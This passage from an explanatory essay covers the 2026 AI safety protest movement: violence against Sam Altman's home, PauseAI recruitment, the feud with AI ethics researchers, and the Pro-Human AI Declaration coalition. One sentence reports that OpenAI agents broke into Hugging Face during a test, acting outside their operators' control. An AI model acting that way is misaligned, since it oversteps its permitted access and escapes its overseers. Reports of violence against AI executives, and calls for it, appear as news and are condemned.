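A more serious attack followed in the early hours of 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple of years. PauseAI said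 it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Within 48 hours police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house. The two reportedly had no connection with the first suspect, and police released them while the investigation continued.

Thirty-four messages on a server that anyone can join are weak evidence against PauseAI. But the attack exposed a real difficulty for campaigners who say that AI companies are about to kill everyone, because a listener may conclude that violence is justified. Transformer argues for more organising, since a movement gives angry people something useful to do. It adds that decades of dire warnings about the climate have led to little violence against oil executives. Leicht draws the opposite lesson, fearing that extremists will discredit reasonable organisations. PauseAI rules out alliances with anyone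 it expects to encourage violence. It thinks it could reverse the damage from such an association by acting fast, but that the damage would otherwise be catastrophic.

### Since the summer of 2026

The Hugging Face hack and Coxon's resignation did more for recruitment than any march. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reposted news report, Fournes said that about 100 people a week volunteered for PauseAI after the hack, twice as many as before, and that 681 volunteered in the week of Coxon's warning. Signing up is easy, though, and turnout at protests remained modest. In *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026), Torrez counted about two dozen protesters outside the technology conference on 17 September. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that campaigners held a nationwide protest in October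 for a freeze on AI development. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that hundreds joined another London march in November.

Criticism of Anthropic, long the company safety advocates trusted most, also became more public. The day before it sold shares to the public for the first time, on 19 November, the Center for AI Safety led a statement accusing it of racing towards superintelligence and weakening its safety commitments. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed it. Protesters outside the company's San Francisco offices carried signs reading "Ban RSI", according to Africanews' *US: Protesters demand human control over AI after Anthropic's IPO* (2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. The share sale still raised over $81 billion.

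In late November, 80,000 Hours published a list of tasks for people who can't change careers. Rob Wiblin tells them to talk candidly to friends and family, post their views on social media, contact their elected representatives and correct false claims about AI. He asks them to write their own letters, because form letters count for much less, and to say outright if they fear extinction, so that politicians don't mistake their message for a general complaint about AI. He cites surveys in which over 90% of congressional staff said that a visit or personal email from a constituent would help to sway an undecided member. The staff were describing their own offices, so they may have overstated how much influence constituents have.

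Wiblin thinks the public could have more influence than the AI companies. He argues that the American government could stop the race with little difficulty if that were its top priority, because only a few thousand experts can do the work and a handful of factories make the chips. He says this would require AI risk to be among the country's top two or three concerns. In the autumn, after a sudden jump in public attention, the pollster David Shor ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

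Grace is now trying to raise the alarm more directly. In *Memo: Firebell* (Grace, 2026), she proposes a group whose members endorse a short statement that AI is an emergency and then "make noise" about it, by talking to relatives at Thanksgiving or ringing bells across a city at 8pm. She hopes a single statement will keep the message from drifting as the group grows.

The day after Grace posted her memo, Vael Gates published a roundup of such organisations, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026). The groups wrote most of the entries themselves and nobody has independently verified their claims, so the roundup is a better guide to what they are attempting than to what they have achieved. Gates argues that grassroots work may be the most underfunded part of AI safety given its urgency, and that money would help most within weeks. Gates has a stake in this as the founder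 of Humans in Control (2026), a cross-party group that wants to make AI safeguards a significant issue in the 2028 election, which would be too late if Rodriguez is right about how little time is left.

MIRI has promised to march on Washington if 100,000 people sign up to join, more than 300 times as many as PauseAI counted at its record protest in February.

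## The dispute with AI ethics researchers

When AI safety campaigners began addressing the public in 2023, AI ethics researchers had been criticising the same companies for years, and some had suffered for it. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. In 2023 Rolling Stone asked Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to warn about superintelligence, about the harms she had described. He called the prospect of AI replacing us "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", as Silva and Serena Oduro recall in *Whose Safety?* (2026).

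The hostility predates ChatGPT. In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone's *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* described one camp that thought long-term worries were overblown and another that thought they were far more important than anything else. By 2023, governments and newspapers were listening to the second camp. According to Bristow and colleagues, who collected both sides' grievances, some AI ethics researchers felt that this camp had hijacked their conversation. They also noticed that companies that had punished their own critics were now investing in AI safety.

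### Whether extinction is a distraction

Money, talent and attention are limited, so critics argue that whatever goes to preventing a speculative catastrophe is unavailable to help people AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the result "deferred justice". Some campaigners' remarks have invited this criticism. When Democracy Now! asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Cancer and war would also cease to matter, so his argument is no help in deciding how to divide efforts today.

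Published research gives little sign that AI safety has crowded out AI ethics. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 a year to 1,282 and overtook ethics papers in 2025. But ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, roughly as fast as the conferences grew. Nobody can check whether ethics research would have grown faster without competition from safety research.

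The critics have better evidence in the rules that AI companies write for themselves. The leading developers publish frameworks listing the dangerous abilities that would make them add safeguards. These cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but Silva and Oduro point out that most have no threshold for racial discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks do address discrimination. Experiments have tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms, but they can't show what a company or a ministry leaves out of its rules.

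Which harms should come first depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that some AI ethics papers argue that fears of losing control assume abilities the systems in use often lack. That argument was stronger in 2022 than it has been since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The break-in was far from an extinction event, but it showed that AI systems can act outside their operators' control.

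Safety advocates often reply that society can worry about two things at once. That is true, but 80,000 Hours now asks people to leave work on malaria for AI safety, which makes sense only if talent is scarce. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should accept that AI safety will take attention from other problems, while someone who thinks the chance is negligible has good reason to object.

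AI safety researchers complain in turn that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to act on. The complaint is unfair to much of AI ethics, which has also produced practical tools such as model cards, short documents that describe how developers tested a model and where it performs badly.

### Helping to build what they fear

AI ethics researchers accuse the movement of complicity with AI companies. The charge is well documented, since people close to the movement helped start or finance DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who shares the movement's fear that AI could cause human extinction, makes much the same charge.

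AI ethics researchers add that talk of extinction helps the companies even when it is sincere, because it makes their products sound immensely powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. Bristow and colleagues also describe how it can prompt frightened legislators to ask company executives for advice, and lead to rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. A company can call for regulation of some future machine while avoiding questions about copyright, surveillance and low pay. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), says AI companies use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

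A warning can be useful to a company and still be correct. The industry also funds candidates who oppose strict rules, which it would have little reason to do if talk of extinction were mainly good marketing. Campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligence, or who accused Anthropic of recklessness the day before its share sale, are hardly promoting the companies.

This reply works for PauseAI and MIRI, but less well for people who join a leading AI company because they think careful people should be the ones to build dangerous AI. They may be right, but every company in the race can make the same argument, and each new entrant makes it harder for the others to slow down.

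### Where the ideas came from

In 2024 Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, published a paper on what they called the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance humans, and the next three ideologies concern superhuman AI or new kinds of minds that spread through space. Gebru and Torres argue that the push to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

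Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, sets out Gebru and Torres's evidence. Eugenicists first developed transhumanism, the other ideologies are closely connected to it, and many of the same people belong to several of the communities. Gebru and Torres quote discriminatory remarks by prominent members, point to their support for Charles Murray, notorious for his claims about race and intelligence, and trace the communities' preoccupation with IQ to the early eugenicists. They also compare the bundle to a religion, with a paradise if AGI goes well and an apocalypse if it doesn't. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that people who want to rush AI and people who dread it share these origins.

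Even if all this is right, it can't settle whether AI might kill everyone. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in algorithms. His motives don't make their results wrong. Likewise, whether the argument that a capable system would resist being switched off is sound doesn't depend on who first thought of it.

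The fullest reply is Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that Silicon Valley's debates rest on shared assumptions, such as that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future, but argues that Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions, about voting and the rule of law, and nobody would call them one party. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen has written that any slowdown "will cost lives". Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to enhance humans or settle space. Gebru and Torres themselves say that not everyone working towards AGI holds these views.

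Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts, because anyone who believed that AI might kill us within 30 years would worry about it, whatever their philosophy. That is true if the risk is high, but at low estimates a donor's choice between AI safety and bednets still depends on whether future people count morally.

The history matters more when an argument rests on judgement. Readers can check a valid proof without trusting whoever wrote it, but Ord's odds of an AI catastrophe are an informed guess, as is Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what safety spending achieves. Members of a small community with a shared background may make the same mistakes in such guesses. They also have to say which futures would count as good, and a tradition that ranks people by intelligence is a poor guide to that. This is a reason to get estimates from other kinds of people, but it doesn't show whether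 the current estimates are too high or too low.

Apart from its historical claims, the TESCREAL paper argues that engineers can test a bridge or a drug for a definite use, but nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build systems for well-defined tasks instead of AGI. Many AI safety researchers would agree that nobody can test AGI adequately. According to Brennan, Torres has also supported a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is much the same policy that Yudkowsky wants.

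### Who gets to define safety

Critics describe the typical AI safety researcher as a highly educated, secular white man from a comfortable background. The crowds at some of the movement's protests fit that description, as does its early recruitment from a few elite universities. The linguist Emily Bender, who wrote the language-model paper with Gebru, has said that such people fear extinction because they're "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first".

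That might explain why they noticed this danger before others, but it doesn't make the danger imaginary. Extinction would also kill the people the movement fails to represent. Who works in the field matters more for smaller decisions, such as which risks a developer tests for and which side effects it tolerates.

*Whose Safety?* tries to measure this. Silva and Oduro start from the cultural theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he represented all of humanity. They conclude that harms that would reach him count as catastrophes, while harms to Black people count as bias. Of the 2,182 safety papers in their sample, eight mentioned race in the title or abstract and none named Black communities. 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

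The definitions partly explain this result. Silva and Oduro usually classified papers on social bias in language models as ethics, which removed many of the papers most likely to discuss race from the safety group. They acknowledge this and offer other measures that they say don't depend on the classification, but one of these, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on it. Few AI ethics papers name Black communities either (77 of 4,226). At that rate, about 40 safety papers would have named them, so finding none is striking, though the classification may account for much of the gap. The 11% figure is also misleading, because a paper that mentioned only catastrophic risk didn't count as mentioning harm to people.

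A smaller finding is more convincing. Several papers in the sample showed that toxic-language filters and alignment training worked badly for racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These are failures of safety measures, but the researchers presented their work as ethics, so safety researchers who read only their own field could easily miss it.

Judging by the same data, academic AI safety research seems much less focused on catastrophe than either its campaigners or its critics suggest. Only 28 of the safety papers dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Most were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave well. However, some of that work may help to prevent a catastrophe, and the sample leaves out the preprints and company reports where much safety research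 appears.

### Starting from the people affected

The AI Resist List, launched on 20 May 2026, starts with people who already object to something AI companies are doing to them, whereas AI safety campaigners started with a theory about the future and then looked for supporters. The journalist Karen Hao created the list with DAIR, the British group We and AI, and the Refugee Law Lab at York University in Canada. *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) describes how two journalists with experience of migration and borders, Wael Qarssifi and Verónica Martínez, did the first research. The team contacted every group before publication and included only those that consented, except for one person it couldn't reach, whose case had been documented in a lawsuit. Nearly six in ten of the entries tied to a region come from outside the rich West.

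*Karen Hao's AI Resist List* (spitevillage, 2026) quotes Hao's announcement that the list had roughly 30 examples at its launch. In Japan, a union petitioned a labour commission to make IBM disclose the data its AI used to help set wages, and won concessions in a settlement. In Nairobi, data labellers formed an association that now has nearly 900 members. Residents of Quilicura in Chile, which has had to share its water with data centres, spent 12 hours answering 25,000 prompts from 68 countries on a website that looked like a chatbot.

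None of these people needed to believe in superintelligence. Some of their efforts, such as a lawsuit against a huge data centre planned for OpenAI in New Mexico, would still slow AI down. Others, such as demands for better pay for data workers, would do little to reduce the risk of extinction. Molnar helps run one of the organisations behind the list. The list's creators chose the examples to give people hope, so it can't show how often such resistance succeeds.

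### Attempts at peace

Prunkl and Whittlestone made an early attempt to clarify the dispute from inside the institutions involved; Prunkl worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. They argued that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme. For example, an unfair algorithm in use today may entrench inequality for generations. The confusion had already caused misunderstandings, as when the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon, although Bostrom's argument had never required it to come soon.

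Bristow and colleagues point out that people's views on timing, regulation, open models and corporate power don't divide neatly into two camps. They suggest separating the general aim of AI safety from any particular version of it, so that people can keep the aim and discard the utopian parts. They also ask people to say publicly when they agree with the other side. The subject was so sensitive that they withheld some references and didn't name those who commented on drafts.

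Joint letters have required less philosophical agreement between the two sides. Bristow and colleagues mention letters asking the EU to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act, calling for restrictions on nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, and asking companies to give legal protection to independent researchers who test their models. Researchers who test for racist answers and those who test for bioweapon recipes both need that protection, even if they don't share each other's fears. The Pro-Human AI Declaration is a later attempt at a similar approach with a much wider range of groups.

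Academic papers on AI safety and AI ethics ignore the other field far more often than they attack it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score 3,536 papers on how they dealt with the other field. About 95% barely engaged with it, 59 papers tried to connect the two fields, and only 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack. The counts are uncertain because the researchers at first agreed only moderately with the model and revised some of their own scores after reading its reasons. They also didn't study social media, where the quarrel has been much louder.

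Few researchers connect AI safety and AI ethics. In Roytburg and Miller's study of 6,442 conference papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of the papers provided over 85% of the links between the two. Yet about half of the authors with more than one paper had used the vocabulary of both fields, so many researchers may be closer to the other field than their collaborations suggest.

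Some AI ethics researchers would work with AI safety advocates on the modest condition that the advocates acknowledge that talking about extinction benefits AI companies, whether or not the danger is real. Others have proposed that AI safety funders support artists as a gesture of goodwill, which would cost more. Campaigners who already protest outside Anthropic's offices could easily admit that talk of extinction helps AI companies, but this is harder for people who hope to work at those companies.

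## Alliances with unions, churches and both political parties

The Future of Life Institute has built its broadest alliances around demands that people can sign without sharing a philosophy. On 22 October 2025, it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. Under the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the ban would last until the public strongly supported development and scientists broadly agreed that it "will be done safely and controllably". The statement's short introduction lists people's concerns, from humans becoming economically obsolete to extinction.

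More than 800 public figures had signed at the launch, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures. A later count reached 71,390, more than twice the total for the 2023 pause letter, and included about 5,000 from Ekō, a campaigning organisation that ran the same petition.

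The signatories had much more varied backgrounds than those in 2023. The institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell alongside a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, Prince Harry, and the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed.

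Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said at the launch that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute's own poll doesn't support this. It found that 5% of Americans liked the current unregulated development, while the other 95% wanted something else or had no opinion. It also found that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

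### Ninety guests in New Orleans

Three months later the institute brought about 90 people to a Marriott in New Orleans to agree on something longer. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, a report for The Verge, describes church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, pro-Trump commentators and progressives who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president, all in one room. Tegmark had invited them, and they didn't know who else was coming until they walked in. He had tried out the idea at an earlier meeting in Manhattan.

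The biographies published with the Future of Life Institute's draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) list a faith liaison and a labour organiser among the institute's staff, and one employee described religious communities as "influential avenues for change". The guests came from civil liberties groups, a conservative think tank, a church's AI governance office, parents' campaigns and most of the well-known AI safety organisations. One progressive group wrote that the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety was counterproductive for both sides.

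The institute chose not to invite anyone from the AI industry. In 2017 it had gathered over 100 researchers and executives at Asilomar in California to write 23 principles for AI, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind endorsed. Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that companies tend to dominate such events through their size and money. Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, said that his former colleagues now headed corporations racing one another to build artificial general intelligence, and that the American government was backing them when it could have restrained them. But Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to lead AI at Microsoft, has since signed the resulting document.

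*Keep the Future Human*, Richardson's account for the G20 Interfaith Forum, reports discussions of three questions, none of them about extinction: whether AI would concentrate wealth and power, whether it would erode human dignity, and how it would affect freedom and privacy. Participants compared the big technology platforms to feudal manors, and worried about chatbots that imitate intimacy and about despair among young men. Aguirre warned in his opening speech that superintelligence tends to absorb power instead of distributing it.

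Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show *War Room*, was surprised at how quickly people agreed. Every position won the approval of at least 94% of those present, so at most five or six people rejected any one of them. However, the organisers had chosen the guests, and nobody there had business interests at stake.

The result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), appeared on 4 March. It has 33 principles under five themes: human control of AI, limits on concentrated power, the protection of childhood and human relationships, personal liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. (An AFP report in TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* gives 34, probably because the draft listed the principle on honesty about capabilities twice.) More than 40 organisations backed it at first, and 313 organisations and 908 individuals now do.

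An AI safety group therefore started this campaign, but other organisations helped to draft the declaration. According to *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*, an NBC News report, they included the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America, while the institute brought them together and ran the process. (NBC discloses that the reporter's fellowship came from a centre that the institute has helped to fund.) The institute wrote the preamble alone. The draft asked signatories to agree only with "the spirit" of the principles.

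### Whose principles they are

A longtermist concerned only with extinction would have written a much shorter document. The table sorts all 33 principles by who mainly benefits from them.

| Whom it serves | Number | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| People worried about extinction or permanent loss of control | 7 | Humans stay in control; humans can understand and override AI; no race to superintelligence; an off-switch; no systems that copy or improve themselves or resist shutdown; independent review before building highly autonomous systems; no lock-in of society's future |
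| Both | 10 | Honesty about capabilities; no monopolies; democratic consent to major changes; trustworthiness; no using AI to escape liability; developer liability; criminal penalties for executives; independent safety standards; no undue company influence over regulators; traceable failures |
| Mainly other members | 16 | Shared prosperity; no bailouts or exemptions; solving real problems; family and community bonds; protection of children; children's right to grow; mental-health testing of chatbots; labels on AI content; no posing as human; no addictive design; no legal personhood; civil liberties; data rights; psychological privacy; no enfeeblement; professional duties of care |

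Some of these principles could be categorized differently. A longtermist might want the principle against enfeeblement, for example, because people who rely on AI for everything could gradually lose control of it. But moving a few wouldn't change the overall balance. About a fifth of the text concerns extinction, and half concerns matters that a longtermist would rank far lower.

The declaration never mentions extinction. It comes closest in calling for criminal penalties for executives responsible for "catastrophic harm" and opposing AI control of weapons of mass destruction. Yet its policy on superintelligence is nearly as strict as the October statement's. Both call for development to stop until there is public support and scientific consensus on safety, but the declaration requires scientists to agree only that it "can" be done safely, while the October statement said "will". This is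 a lower bar because a company could be able to build something safely and still do it carelessly. The declaration also goes beyond the October statement by ruling out AI systems that improve themselves autonomously, as protesters outside Anthropic's offices demanded in November.

### What each member gained and gave up

AI safety campaigners got a teachers' union, evangelical leaders and Steve Bannon to sign a declaration calling for a ban on superintelligence. In return, they gave up the explicit warning about extinction and accepted ideas that some longtermists dislike. The declaration says that AI must never have legal personhood, while MacAskill wants people to investigate whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. In Bostrom's largest estimates of the value of the future, most of the value comes from minds running on computers, which many of the signatories would hardly regard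 as a human future.

Requiring public support is also awkward for longtermists. If the public never consented, the ban would never end, even if scientists had solved the alignment problem. By Bostrom's definition, permanently giving up most of humanity's potential is an existential catastrophe. Teachers and clergy have more reason to favor the requirement, because a perfectly controllable superintelligence could still take people's jobs and weaken their communities.

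The alliance appealed to unions because it gave them greater numbers. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, couldn't attend the meeting but helped with the drafting. She told Nguyen that her union could put only so much pressure on lawmakers by itself, but that an alliance with other unions, religious organisations and people from the other political party would make lawmakers nervous. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, also signed.

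The unions got less for workers than they wanted, though. The declaration asks for shared prosperity and for democratic decisions about the future of work, but says nothing about collective bargaining or copyright. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which the American union federation AFL-CIO set up, attached a statement of its own. It supports "the spirit" of the principles, affirms the five theme headings, and adds eight demands that include both of the missing subjects. It also insists on the limits of the technology and says that people shouldn't accept AI adoption as inevitable, which is some distance from believing that AI will soon surpass everyone at everything. (The AFL-CIO itself did not sign, and The Verge had to correct its first report on this point.)

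Religious groups got principles on family, children, religious practice and the difference between persons and machines. Richardson reports that participants in New Orleans had stressed the need to preserve human personhood in law and culture. The religious groups gave up very little, because the text avoids the subjects on which they and the progressives disagree. Conservatives accepted criminal liability for executives and broad sharing of AI's profits.

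Progressives accepted some large gaps in the principles, which don't mention the environment or racial discrimination, the main concern of many AI ethics researchers. Allen recalls the guests readily agreeing that AI alone should never control lethal weapons, but the published text names only weapons of mass destruction. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, still signed it.

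The alliance has supporters from both parties, but neither party has joined it. Its best-known political supporters are former officials, broadcasters and activists, not current lawmakers. Alan Minsky, who heads the Progressive Democrats of America, told Nguyen that he couldn't foresee opposition from the left or the right. However, AFP reports that White House officials fiercely criticize the Future of Life Institute, accusing it of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China.

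### Two organisations with similar names

The Future of Life Institute is behind both the declaration and the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which are separate. Aguirre founded the coalition with Tomicah Tillemann, Lara Galinsky, Max Henderson of Ergo Impact and the businessman Frank McCourt, whose organisation Project Liberty campaigns for people to have control over their data. Tillemann is the coalition's chief executive and Galinsky is its executive director. Its steering committee includes Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, and Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal.

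It has over 50 member organisations on four continents, mostly think tanks, research centres and advocacy groups such as the Atlantic Council and Aspen Digital. They work in five areas: coordinating policy, designing AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", building cooperation among countries other than the United States and China, developing messages that move people to act, and creating demand for better products. The programme aims to build a different AI industry, and none of the five areas is about extinction. The group is also closer to insider advocacy than to a mass movement, since most of its members have experts and contacts but few ordinary supporters to mobilise.

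Humans First, which NBC describes as a nonpartisan group that campaigns to raise awareness about the future of AI, wants to recruit ordinary supporters. Joe Allen is a senior fellow and Alex McCoy is Head of Left Coalition, so the group has people who can talk to each political side in familiar terms. Allen told the guests in New Orleans that nobody can "engineer" a pro-human movement with money or media and that a declaration can only inspire one.

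### The case against a big tent

Anton Leicht expects a mass movement to demand bad laws. According to Transformer, he also thinks a clumsy one could ruin AI safety's main assets, which are the credibility of its experts and a vague public preference for regulation. His other objection is that a broad campaign would end up dropping extinction, the one subject he thinks should be at its centre. Bills lose provisions on their way to becoming law, and politicians are most likely to cut those that the fewest voters have asked for. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group.

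John Sherman, a former television producer, is the clearest example of lost credibility. The Center for AI Safety hired him as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language. Sherman's own main concern is extinction, so the episode is a warning about passionate speakers and does not show that unions or churches would embarrass the cause.

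Another objection is that a campaign that talks mainly about today's chatbots may encourage governments to picture superintelligence as an improved chatbot. Some people in AI safety believe that only drastic measures would help, such as an international halt to the most advanced AI development or strict limits on who may own powerful chips. Governments would have to make real sacrifices and enforce such rules for years, which they are unlikely to do if they picture superintelligence that way. The objection has little force for someone who thinks safety testing and liability would bring most of the benefit, because a legislator can vote for those without understanding superintelligence.

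### The case for allies

McCoy replies to Leicht that Congress will legislate on AI whether or not AI safety groups like it, and that organised voters will shape what it passes. He thinks persuasion alone can't compete with the industry's money. Leading the Future, the industry's network of political committees, claims to have raised $140 million, while the Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign of early 2026 had a budget of up to $8 million. AI safety groups are unlikely to win by outspending the industry, but unions and churches have members who vote.

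Sherman, who now runs his own group, GuardRail Now, wants campaigners to take "side roads" to extinction risk by starting with what already worries people, such as their children or a data centre near the school. Leicht could cite the Seismic poll as evidence that allies will abandon the issue of extinction, while Sherman could cite it as evidence that campaigners who talk about nothing else will remain few.

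McCoy also argues that all these complaints have the same cause: unaccountable investors and executives are gathering enormous power. That explains why the alliance holds together, but it only partly accounts for the risk of extinction. A publicly owned laboratory answerable to voters could also build a system that nobody can control. If Congress broke up the AI companies and shared out their profits, investors and executives would have much less power, but the alignment problem would be just as hard.

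In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters for its *New Poll* (2026). It found that 69% wanted a ban on superintelligence until someone proves it safe, compared with 73% who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. This suggests that the ban need not embarrass the allies in a popular campaign. However, the poll had people choose between opposing statements, which measures their preferences when asked but not whether they would vote on the issue.

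### Agreeing on a word

A "conflationary alliance" is one whose members agree on a word but mean different things by it. A broad coalition doesn't have to be one. If a priest wants a particular machine banned for the sake of human dignity, and an engineer wants it banned because it might escape, they are still making the same demand. Their alliance becomes conflationary if they disagree, perhaps without noticing, about which machine to ban. They can still campaign together, but the disagreement becomes a problem when someone has to write a definition into law.

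Stuart Russell supported the October statement as a safety requirement for a technology that its own developers say could cause human extinction. He said it wasn't a ban "in the usual sense", although the text calls for a prohibition. Joseph Gordon-Levitt said that when AI companies talk about superintelligence, they really mean systems that imitate people, "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. The statement, however, defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A law using that definition would meet Russell's concern but still allow the sale of every product Gordon-Levitt complained about.

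Allies also mean different things by "control." To Nate Soares of MIRI, it means being able to stop or correct a system smarter than humans. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute wants workers to help decide when and how employers introduce AI. An employer could consult its staff about every new AI tool even if the company that made the tool was losing control of it.

Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition supporting the same document, appeals to people angry about billionaires, surveillance, propaganda, and energy and healthcare bills. Its organisers want a million signatures, according to *Pro Human Declaration*. People who sign because of their electricity bills also endorse a ban on superintelligence, but a politician who studied their reasons might conclude that cheaper electricity would satisfy them.

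The declaration handles this better than the October statement. It lists separate principles on chatbots, children, labels and work, so members can ask for those things by name instead of packing them into the word "superintelligence". But a list is easy to divide. A company could offer to label AI content, withdraw companion apps for children and accept liability for harm if Congress left it free to build whatever it liked. Many members could take that offer and reasonably call it a victory, but AI safety campaigners would have lost the limits on development that they came for.

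### What has followed

The institute's early results after the declaration fit Leicht's fears fairly well. Five days after the declaration was published, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps, according to a notice listed with Hardin (2026), *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*. This may help some families and gives the institute an ally in a large Republican state, but it does nothing directly about superintelligence. In November's local elections, voters concentrated on data centres, which the declaration doesn't mention.

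However, nobody has yet traded the ban away. It remains in a document that hundreds of organisations signed, and Bengio and Russell, whose expert standing Leicht would want to protect, endorsed both texts. The members of Congress who asked to see Soares after the Hugging Face hack wanted to talk about extinction. That is not evidence that the coalition works, or that campaigners have to raise extinction indirectly.

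Little evidence so far supports McCoy's hope that allied groups will bring their members' votes. The Future of Life Institute is a charity and can't campaign for candidates, so any electoral pressure has to come from the unions, churches and advocacy groups that signed. They would have to use their own money and political influence on superintelligence, though they have older priorities. None of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's eight demands is about superintelligence.

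## Whether to join artists in their fight over copyright

The Pro-Human AI Declaration does not mention copyright, but copyright was what first turned many artists against AI companies, months before PauseAI existed. In early December 2022, AI-generated pictures began to appear on the front page of ArtStation, a website where film and game artists show their portfolios. On 13 December its members started posting the same image, a red "no" sign over the letters "AI". By the next day thousands had done so and the image filled the site's trending page, according to PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022).

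The artists objected that pictures made from a typed prompt now appeared beside work that had taken hundreds of hours, and that companies had trained their image generators on artists' work without asking. ArtStation replied that it didn't want to be a "gatekeeper" that stifled AI research. On 16 December it introduced a "NoAI" tag, meant to keep a picture out of training. But artists had to add the tag to each picture separately, so the protest continued. People have argued ever since about whether artists should have to opt out or companies should have to get permission first.

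That month the Concept Art Association, a group of artists who design characters and worlds for films and games, asked the public for $270,000 to press its case in Washington. Its appeal, *Protecting Artists from AI Technologies*, set aside $187,500 for a full-time lobbyist. It has raised $285,560 from 5,191 donors, about $55 each, which suggests a grassroots campaign. The association wrote that it was "not anti-tech". It wanted companies to train only on public-domain or properly purchased material, to get artists' permission before using their work, and to pay them each time a model drew on it. It also wanted companies to remove the work they had already taken, even if that meant destroying existing models.

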